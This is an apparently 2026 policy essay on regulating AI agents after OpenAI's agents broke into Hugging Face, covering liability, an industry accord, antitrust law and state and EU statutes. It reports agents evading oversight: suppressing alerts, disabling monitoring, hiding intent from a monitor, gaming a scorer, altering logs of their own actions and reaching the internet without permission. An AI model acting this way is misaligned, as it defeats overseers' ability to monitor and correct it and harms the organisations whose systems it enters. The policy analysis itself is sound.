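Monitoring may also be less reliable than OpenAI hopes. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Vaid also describes earlier experiments in which researchers rewarded models for satisfying a monitor, and the models kept cheating but hid their intentions.

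### Harm or near miss?

Hugging Face suffered a loss. The agents gained deep access to its systems, took credentials and a limited amount of private data, and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face then had to investigate and clean up. A court could treat this loss as an injury, even if nobody was physically hurt and the economic damage was as small as Amodei says.

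For everyone else, the incident was a near miss. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Agents with the same access and a destructive goal could have done much more damage. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and one of the independent investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one we get.

A binding rule prompted by the attack would fit the prediction that rules come only after harm, if a data breach counts as harm. But the prediction would then no longer imply that the public must wait for a disaster, because this breach was modest. It did less damage than any of the football episodes, in which players had died or left the field on carts.

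### California's suit and the case for liability

Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and he sued the company on November 16. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate protection and became a public nuisance. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments, a cost that economists would call an externality.

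In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI officials had told it of more than 80 losses of control during testing. According to the complaint, the company then answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports and engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The last point has some support, as The Decoder reports that Anthropic disclosed similar incidents and that METR has documented dozens more across the major companies. In football, however, a club could not have escaped a penalty for running a bounty pool by showing that other clubs ran them too.

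California wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make the company give up profits from the risky conduct, restore money that others lost, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The penalties could be trivial. They would total $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, or $1.75 million if it counted each of the 700 attacking agents. An order to change practices is therefore likely to matter more than the fines.

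Supporters of liability can point out that California needed no new statute and sued less than four months after OpenAI admitted its role, whereas the NFL took 26 months to penalise the Saints. However, California has only filed a complaint so far. Liability also lets the developer, which knows its own systems best, choose its precautions. The OpenAI case is promising for this approach because the defendant is rich, the victim is known and the company has published much of the evidence itself.

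Ordinary damages would still have little effect here because they are based on the loss that occurred, and Hugging Face's loss was small. A company that avoids a catastrophe by luck therefore pays almost nothing. The public nuisance claim partly addresses this problem because the plaintiff asks the court to stop a continuing danger before it injures anyone else.

Liability also requires an identifiable defendant. When a footballer commits a foul, his shirt number identifies him, and it is clear which club employs him. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect its agents to it until July 20. Cable and colleagues could not confidently say whose agents had tried to hack Library and Archives Canada in May and June, although the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents. Those agents presumably have an owner, but Canada would not know whom to sue.

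The problem will grow as capable models spread. OpenAI expects other models, including open ones that anyone can download, to match these abilities soon. Somebody could then run an agent anonymously on rented computers, or lose control of it and not report it. Courts could make the model's developer or the company that rented out the computers pay for the damage, but either may have had no way to notice or stop the attack. Requiring agents to carry an identifier would help victims trace a careless company's agents, but it would help much less against an operator who removes the identifier.

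## The White House accord and the companies' attempts to write shared rules

On September 29, 2026, less than three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, leaders of six technology companies signed shared safety promises at the White House. The accord is the closest the AI industry has come to writing rules for itself, but it gives nobody the power to punish a company that breaks them. Two months later, Dario Amodei, who had signed it for Anthropic, was asking Congress for a law. Agreements among rivals are hard to enforce, and signing some of them carries legal risk under American competition law.

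### Amodei's case for slowing down

The push for shared rules began on September 12 with the first of Amodei's two essays. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models, but slowly enough to make each one safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it.

He wanted this now for two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

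People had proposed a pause as early as 2023. Amodei thinks it made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He writes that studying the dangers of those early models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk now, because today's models cheat and deceive in ways researchers can examine.

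Amodei's plan had three parts: outside evaluators working within each company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The evaluators would report incidents and examine both the finished product and how the company trains its models. That would cover a failure like the one in July, which happened during a test. Amodei concedes that some of the coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs the government's support.

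According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Seventeen days later, Huang signed the White House accord along with the others. He had little to object to, since none of the accord's main provisions limits how fast a company may develop AI.

### What the accord requires

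Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and President Trump signed the document. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is about a page long, plus the signatures. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is supposed to set up four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length.

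| Layer | Who does the work | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company's staff | Monitor models during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways |
| Internal checks | A team inside the company | Make sure the controls work as intended and the company fixes any problems |
| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work as intended |
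| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receive reports from the staff and auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems |

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the clause on hacking to incidents from that summer that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had disclosed, including four in which Anthropic's Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission. The controls also apply during training, so the accord covers models that a company never releases.

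The external auditor checks only whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a weak control can pass. Before the July attack, OpenAI had monitoring software that it did not run on its hacking evaluations. An auditor could have found that the software worked perfectly wherever OpenAI had switched it on. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, writes more generally in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies are free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

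The companies can also choose their own overseers. The accord names no auditors and is not legally binding, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). The auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own directors. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented this as a safeguard, saying boards would review the reports independently, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). But none of the four layers requires a company to show the reports to the government, the public or the other signatories.

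Under the four layers, each company polices only itself, although Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The closest they come to supervising each other is a promise to meet regularly and work out standards and best practices.

Trump called the accord morally binding. A company that ignores it breaks no new regulation, but consumer protection agencies can treat a broken public promise as deception. California is already suing OpenAI for allegedly misleading the public about its safeguards. A company that announced an outside audit and never arranged one could face a similar claim, but it would be much harder to sue a company that hired a lenient auditor.

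The pledge football men gave Theodore Roosevelt in 1905 also relied on honour, and it did not last the season. The 2026 accord improves on it by requiring someone to check compliance, but the arrangement is like each club hiring its own referee, who reports fouls only to the club's owners.

The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg also described the accord as a beginning, and it leaves room for later laws.

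### What the companies did next

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed legislation and named five principles for it. Parekh summarises how each would work. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do in banks. Companies would have to wait before using a new model to help improve its successor. They could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels unless their safety and security had improved to match.

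Other companies took positions on the same day, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) recount in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with each company having to prove its safeguards before crossing each threshold. They warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. His position was the vaguest of the three, because almost everybody can accept the principle but people disagree about what it requires.

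Anthropic has also acted alone. It has started working with embedded evaluators, and it delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It has moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so the company is free to drop them.

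He insists that no security incident caused the delay. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, a developer gave up part of its lead without a law requiring it and without its own agents having hurt anyone, which contradicts the premise that no competitor can hold back alone. Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, although one morning's price is weak evidence.

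The waiting period shows the limits of a single company's restraint. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help to improve the next one. Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, which the mathematician Olle Häggström finds almost laughable. Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that if six more generations of Claude remain before humans lose control, the 14-day pauses would add 84 days in total. The same calculation gives 360 to 540 days for the proposed legal wait.

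Häggström thinks a company that may be on track to destroy the world should stop whatever its rivals do. That follows if the danger is as great as he believes and if stopping would reduce it. Amodei doubts that stopping would reduce it, because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Readers who side with Amodei can still learn something from the two numbers. Unlike Schelling's hockey player, who would not wear a helmet unless everyone did, Anthropic already follows limited safety rules and is asking for stricter ones that would bind every company.

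### Can competition make the companies safer?

Amodei's theory of the "race to the top" is the best argument for relying on one company's example to influence others. He says that many recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. In the example of five companies, a tested company escaped the trap if customers paid it 3 units more than an untested one. Better recruits could reward it in the same way.

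This mechanism is plausible and needs no regulator. It should work best for practices that recruits can see and that cost less than the talent they attract is worth. It is less likely to work for a long slowdown, since ambitious researchers may prefer the company moving fastest. Most of the evidence is Amodei's own recollection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that applicants may praise a practice to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want.

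Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that Anthropic competes for the lead partly to set an example, but by competing it pushes the other companies to go faster. Amodei admits this tension, and also that a company can set an example to some extent without being in the lead. Whether the strategy is worthwhile depends on whether the example improves safety enough to make up for the acceleration, and nobody has measured either effect.

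Karpf doubts that the embedded evaluators will remain independent. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators at Anthropic would sit beside entry-level staff who earn around $400,000. If the evaluators earn a fifth as much for similar work, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs there. If they earn the same, the money has to come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf instead compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its fraud came to light.

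The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack partly supports both sides. Its findings embarrassed OpenAI, so evaluators can be useful even without legal powers. But OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry, which it could not do if evaluators had a legal right of access. Amodei's November proposal includes that right and the power to block a model, which answers part of Karpf's criticism. Until Congress acts, though, Anthropic's evaluators have access only with the company's permission.

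Wheeler also argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) that self-regulation is not enough and that the country needs a way to make AI companies decide in the public interest. Most people a dangerous AI agent could harm will never sit on a developer's board or receive its auditor's report.

### Would new rules protect the companies that ask for them?

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb, but which make no sense for the many small custom models that businesses use. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, and half for one that takes in $20 million. The rule would then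 protect the large company from competition, even if its author didn't intend it to.

Amodei answers that his rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. That would exempt most of the small firms Sacks mentions, but the threshold is hard to set. If Congress fixes it at a certain level of capability, smaller companies will cross it within a few years as computing gets cheaper. If it rises with the frontier, the law will stop covering abilities that are still dangerous. Sacks is right that the threshold could become a barrier to entry. That is a reason to draft it carefully and revise it often, but not to leave the largest developers unsupervised.

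His objection also applies to the accord he praised. Six large companies will meet regularly to set standards, and small companies are not included. Congress at least has to hear from small companies or their lobbyists.

Zephyr Teachout has a different concern about regulatory capture. She thinks the companies want to escape the laws that already apply to them. Her strongest point is that existing law can restrain them now, while a new system could take years and weaken that law.

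In his second essay, Amodei writes that federal law should mainly set minimum standards, which states could exceed in most areas. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he also says that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from liability. On these points he is closer to Teachout than to many in his industry. But her warning against giving the companies immunity from the laws on collusion still applies, because the second part of his September plan depends on rivals coordinating.

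### Why football may have a league

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Since almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, the Supreme Court applies the law only to unreasonable restraints. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement between competitors automatically, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, which has three steps:

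1. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The defendants must then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible.
3. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and the Justice Department can prosecute flagrant cases as crimes.

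A sports league is an agreement among competitors, so it needs a justification under antitrust law. The Supreme Court recognized one in *NCAA v. Board of Regents of the University of Oklahoma* (1984). Two universities had challenged an NCAA television plan that limited how many games colleges could broadcast. Courts would normally condemn such a limit automatically. The Supreme Court instead applied the rule of reason, because colleges sell a contest, and competitors must agree on rules before a contest can exist. The Court gave the size of the field and the amount of physical violence allowed as examples of necessary rules. It still struck down the television plan because colleges could play football without it.

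Bans on spearing or horse-collar tackles are therefore hard to challenge under antitrust law. But the law does not let a league's clubs cooperate on whatever they like. In *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), a cap maker sued after it lost its licence because the NFL's clubs had agreed to give Reebok exclusive rights to their logos on headwear. The clubs argued that they were acting as a single business, which cannot conspire with itself. The Court unanimously rejected this because the clubs have separate owners and compete for fans, players and sales. It sent the case back for trial under the rule of reason, and noted that the clubs' need to cooperate to produce football would count in their favour.

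For the same reason, the AI companies could not avoid the Sherman Act by creating a joint safety body and calling it one business. They also lack the NFL's best justification for cooperating, which is that a football club needs an opponent before it has anything to sell. Anthropic could still sell Claude if OpenAI closed.

Football's players' union gives the league another legal protection. A salary cap would usually be an illegal agreement among employers to hold down wages. Courts exempt many such restrictions when they come from collective bargaining, because labour law encourages employers and unions to settle terms together. In *Mackey v. NFL* (1976), a federal appeals court limited the exemption to restrictions that mainly affect the bargaining parties, concern a subject such as pay or working conditions, and result from genuine negotiation. In *Brown v. Pro Football* (1996), the Supreme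 Court extended the exemption to wages that the clubs jointly imposed after negotiations broke down.

This exemption covers rules like the 2011 cap on full-contact practices, which the union negotiated. It would do little for AI, where the agents have no union. The companies' engineers could form one and bargain for the right to refuse dangerous work. But a limit on how fast models may improve would mainly affect customers and rivals, so it would probably fail the first condition in *Mackey*.

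### Three agreements the companies might make

**Sharing incident data** is the safest of the three. If OpenAI had told its rivals in June that its agents were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission, the other companies could have checked their own tests, and no customer would have paid more. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law.

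An incident report may also reveal when a model will be ready or what it can do, and rivals could use those details to coordinate their releases or prices. An independent body could collect the reports and remove such details before passing them on. The companies have few legal excuses for not already sharing reports this way.

Courts generally judge industry standards under antitrust law's rule of reason, because buyers benefit when they can compare products. A shared test for whether an agent will break out of a closed system would probably be lawful if the companies used objective criteria and let outsiders take part. The accord's regular meetings could produce such a test.

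Companies can also use standards against competitors, as Sacks fears. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep a plastic rival out of an influential fire safety code. The largest of them and its allies packed the standards association's annual meeting with new members, who voted the plastic product down by 394 to 390. The Supreme Court let the plastic manufacturer's award of damages stand. A test that six incumbents write in private would invite the same suspicion, especially if it suited their own models.

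The legal risk grows when the companies attach a penalty. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a company alleged that a gas industry association had unfairly refused to approve its burner, and that utilities would not supply gas for burners without approval. The Supreme Court held that this described an illegal boycott. If the accord's signatories agreed that Nvidia would sell no chips to a developer that failed their test, the penalty would be powerful, but it would look a lot like the utilities' refusal to supply gas.

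Self-regulation is hard to enforce. Companies can ignore a test that carries no penalties, but rivals who punish one another may break the law. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which several AI companies have considered as a model, can fine and expel brokers because federal securities law authorizes it to and a government agency supervises it. An AI equivalent would probably need a statute too.

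A joint slowdown is the agreement Amodei most wants and the one the Sherman Act treats most harshly. If five rivals agree to release models later, customers get less innovation and may pay more for existing models. A court could treat the pact as a limit on output and condemn it automatically.

Even under the rule of reason, the companies' main defence would be weak. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right. It held that defendants may not justify an agreement under the Sherman Act by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The case for a joint slowdown relies largely on the same kind of argument, that competition makes AI dangerous.

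A careful lawyer would frame the agreement more narrowly. Companies might promise to complete a defined safety test before each release, and argue that the test attracts customers by making agents more trustworthy. A court might accept a short delay for that purpose, but an open-ended cap on capability would be much harder to defend.

The law can obstruct a safety measure by restricting joint delay, but companies may also delay together for worse reasons. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment for reducing pollution. The companies settled without admitting it. If the charge was true, an agreement among rivals had slowed the safety improvement as well as the product. An AI pact could do the same, for example by discouraging a member from adopting better monitoring before the others were ready.

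Trump's approval would not protect a slowdown from antitrust suits either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known of their programme and approved it. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave no immunity unless Congress had authorised it. Even if the current administration declined to sue, customers, state attorneys general or a later administration might.

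Competition law allows companies to slow down separately, so Anthropic did not break it by delaying its own training run, and OpenAI may lawfully see the delay and do the same. But executives who publicly offer to wait if their rivals also wait come closer to making an agreement that could break the law.

### An exemption for security cooperation

Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, as it has for football. In 1961 a federal judge blocked the NFL's clubs from selling their television rights as a package. Within months Congress passed the Sports Broadcasting Act, which let professional leagues do so.

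For AI companies, a competition-law exemption limited to security cooperation would be easier to justify than general immunity. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers a model. It let competitors exchange information about cyber threats and help one another respond without breaking federal competition law. It did not protect price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of information about future competitive plans. Congress also gave it an expiry date and let it lapse for several weeks in 2025.

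An AI exemption along those lines would make it legally safer for companies to share incident reports, and Congress could extend it to common tests. It would not permit a joint slowdown, because the 2015 law left out competitive plans, and the start date of a training run is such a plan. An exemption broad enough to cover a slowdown would also protect the collusion that Teachout fears, unless a public agency had to approve each agreement and could end it.

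Legal permission to cooperate would not make the companies do so, either. In the example of the five companies, each company in a group that tests would gain by leaving the group. If Congress made their agreement lawful, the companies could at least write penalties into a contract and ask a court to enforce them, much as the NFL's clubs accept penalties under the league's constitution. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and a company that expects to gain most from racing has the most reason not to sign.

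Competition law gives rivals much more freedom to lobby the government together than to make agreements among themselves. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not forbid railroads from campaigning jointly for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. This freedom makes regulatory capture possible. It also means that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which cannot agree among themselves to slow down without legal risk, can jointly ask Congress to require a slowdown from every frontier developer in the country, including themselves.

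## Laws that apply to AI agents before a catastrophe

The football argument assumes that no authority forbids the dangerous conduct. This was already untrue for AI agents in July 2026, when California and the European Union had laws on advanced models in force and New York had signed one. None of these laws mentions agents by name. Singapore and the US standards institute have published documents specifically about agents, but following them is voluntary.

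| Instrument | What triggers it | Covers agents | Enforcer and maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Through the model | Attorney general; $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Through the model | State financial regulator and attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Starts January 1, 2027 |
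| EU AI Act, rules on models | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU; extra duties above 10^25 operations | Through the model | The EU's AI Office; 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, rules on high-risk uses | Uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Through the use | Mainly national authorities; same maximum | Starts December 2027 and August 2028 |
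| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | An organisation's decision to use agents | By name | None | Voluntary |
| US standards institute's work on agents | None | By name | None | Voluntary, in progress |

### What California requires

California nearly had a stricter law. In 2024 the legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits of the leading AI companies and a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. Eight of the state's members of Congress called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it set standards by a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener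 that also sets standards by model size.

The law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Developers of these models that have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law also protects employees who handle safety incidents from being fired for reporting serious dangers.

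The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision. The last two cases describe agents well, although the word "agent" never appears.

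The law's weak point is checking compliance. Each company writes its own framework, and the bill's sponsors dropped an independent audit requirement to satisfy opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In August 2026 the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

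The penalties are small too. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. In the example of the five companies, a fine worked only if it exceeded what a company gained by skipping the test. A few weeks' lead over a rival may well be worth more than $1 million.

Supporters of SB 53 see it as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence about risks that later laws can use. That is a sensible reason to begin with disclosure. It also makes the law's treatment of incidents especially important, because incidents provide some of the best evidence.

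### Did OpenAI have to report the July attack?

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

| Critical safety incident | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, causing death or bodily injury | No death or injury |
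| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The case for reporting depends on the last row. The law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes the view that this covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure how well agents hacked the targets they were given. Hundreds of the agents looked for ways to fool the scorer, and some tried to alter the records of their own actions.

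OpenAI would have had good counterarguments. An automatic scorer is not obviously one of the "controls or monitoring" that the statute protects, and the outside investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The state would also have had to show that the episode revealed a materially greater risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. According to California's lawsuit, agents later suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring inside OpenAI, which looks closer to what the legislature had in mind.

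The state did not pursue this argument. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, SB 53 also did not cover the agents' takeover of a German website in May or the break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed. The public's information came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's own account and the investigators OpenAI invited. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

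A duty to report the attack itself would have added little. OpenAI traced the break-in to its agents on July 20 and said so the next day, though the statute would have given it until early August to report. The report would also have been exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

Earlier reports could have mattered much more. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, OpenAI saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission. If the law had required the company to report this, an official could at least have asked what it was doing about the problem. But three of the four kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. California therefore requires companies to publish their plans in advance, but lets them keep most failures private until someone is hurt.

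Wiener believes that SB 1047, the vetoed bill he wrote, would have covered the attack. He has an interest in defending his own bill, and nobody can now test the claim. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local, more modestly, that the bill would have put state policy about two years ahead, with better transparency and auditing by the time the agents broke out.

### New York's faster deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, as the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*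 explains. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, Davis Polk notes. People injured by a model cannot sue under it, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, though they may still have claims under other laws.

New York may have given up the more useful rule in the process. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required companies to report a model that acted on its own in ways no user had requested, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That describes the July attack fairly well. The final act uses California's term, "critical safety incident", and if it gives the term the same meaning, companies will have to report the same few events as in California, but sooner.

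Illinois has also enacted a law that relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two laws.

### The European Union's two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act regulates models and uses separately. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, protect it against theft, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

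The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can enforce these duties with fines from August 2, 2026, a date the EU's recent amendments did not change, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, an amount California could collect only by proving 300 violations.

Even so, the act might not have applied to most of the agents in the July attack. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so OpenAI might still have had some obligations under the act.

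The rules on high-risk uses suit agents better because they depend on what a system does. An agent that screens job applicants would count as high-risk whatever model it ran on. Its developer would have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible, and an employer using it would also have duties. An agent that books flights would usually fall outside these rules.

These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. An amending regulation postponed them, and the law firm Cooley says it took effect on July 27. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into other products. The EU had adopted the delay in June, before the attack. This complicates the comparison with football, because Europe wrote and then postponed its rule before any disaster.

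### Guidance that names agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It recommends that organisations limit the tools and data an agent can reach, make named people responsible for it, require human approval before important steps such as an irreversible payment, and test and monitor the agent once it is running. It also recommends that users know what the agent can do and when to step in. These measures address the practical problem much more directly than a threshold of 10^26 operations does, but the framework sets no penalty for organisations that ignore it.

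The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. One part covers identity and permissions, meaning how a website can tell which agent is visiting, whom it acts for and what it may do. Another covers hijacking, in which hidden instructions on a web page trick an agent into working for somebody else. The institute cannot fine anyone, but its standards can gain legal force later if a legislature writes them into law or a court treats them as evidence of reasonable care.

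Outsiders know little about how developers test agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, surveyed public information about 30 widely used agents. The developers of 25 had published no results from their own safety testing of the agent, and 23 had no public information about outside testing. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. The survey describes the end of 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so disclosure may have improved since then.

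However, SB 53 would not require much improvement of this kind. Its reports cover the model, and the same model can be harmless in a chat window and dangerous when it has access to a terminal and a company's passwords. Most of the agents in the index ran on a handful of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A start-up that builds an agent on another company's model has not necessarily trained a frontier model, so it may have no duties under SB 53, even if its own choices about tools and permissions create the danger.

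### California after the attack

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). On September 9 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets criteria for recognising independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out the audits it covers. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), California is the third state with such a system, after Connecticut and Virginia.

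The new laws cover who may conduct audits, but not whether frontier developers must have their safety frameworks audited. Nine days later, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to require such audits. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he also wanted advice on a kill switch, outside evaluators at AI companies and reports of "loss-of-control incidents". He had vetoed some of these measures two years earlier.

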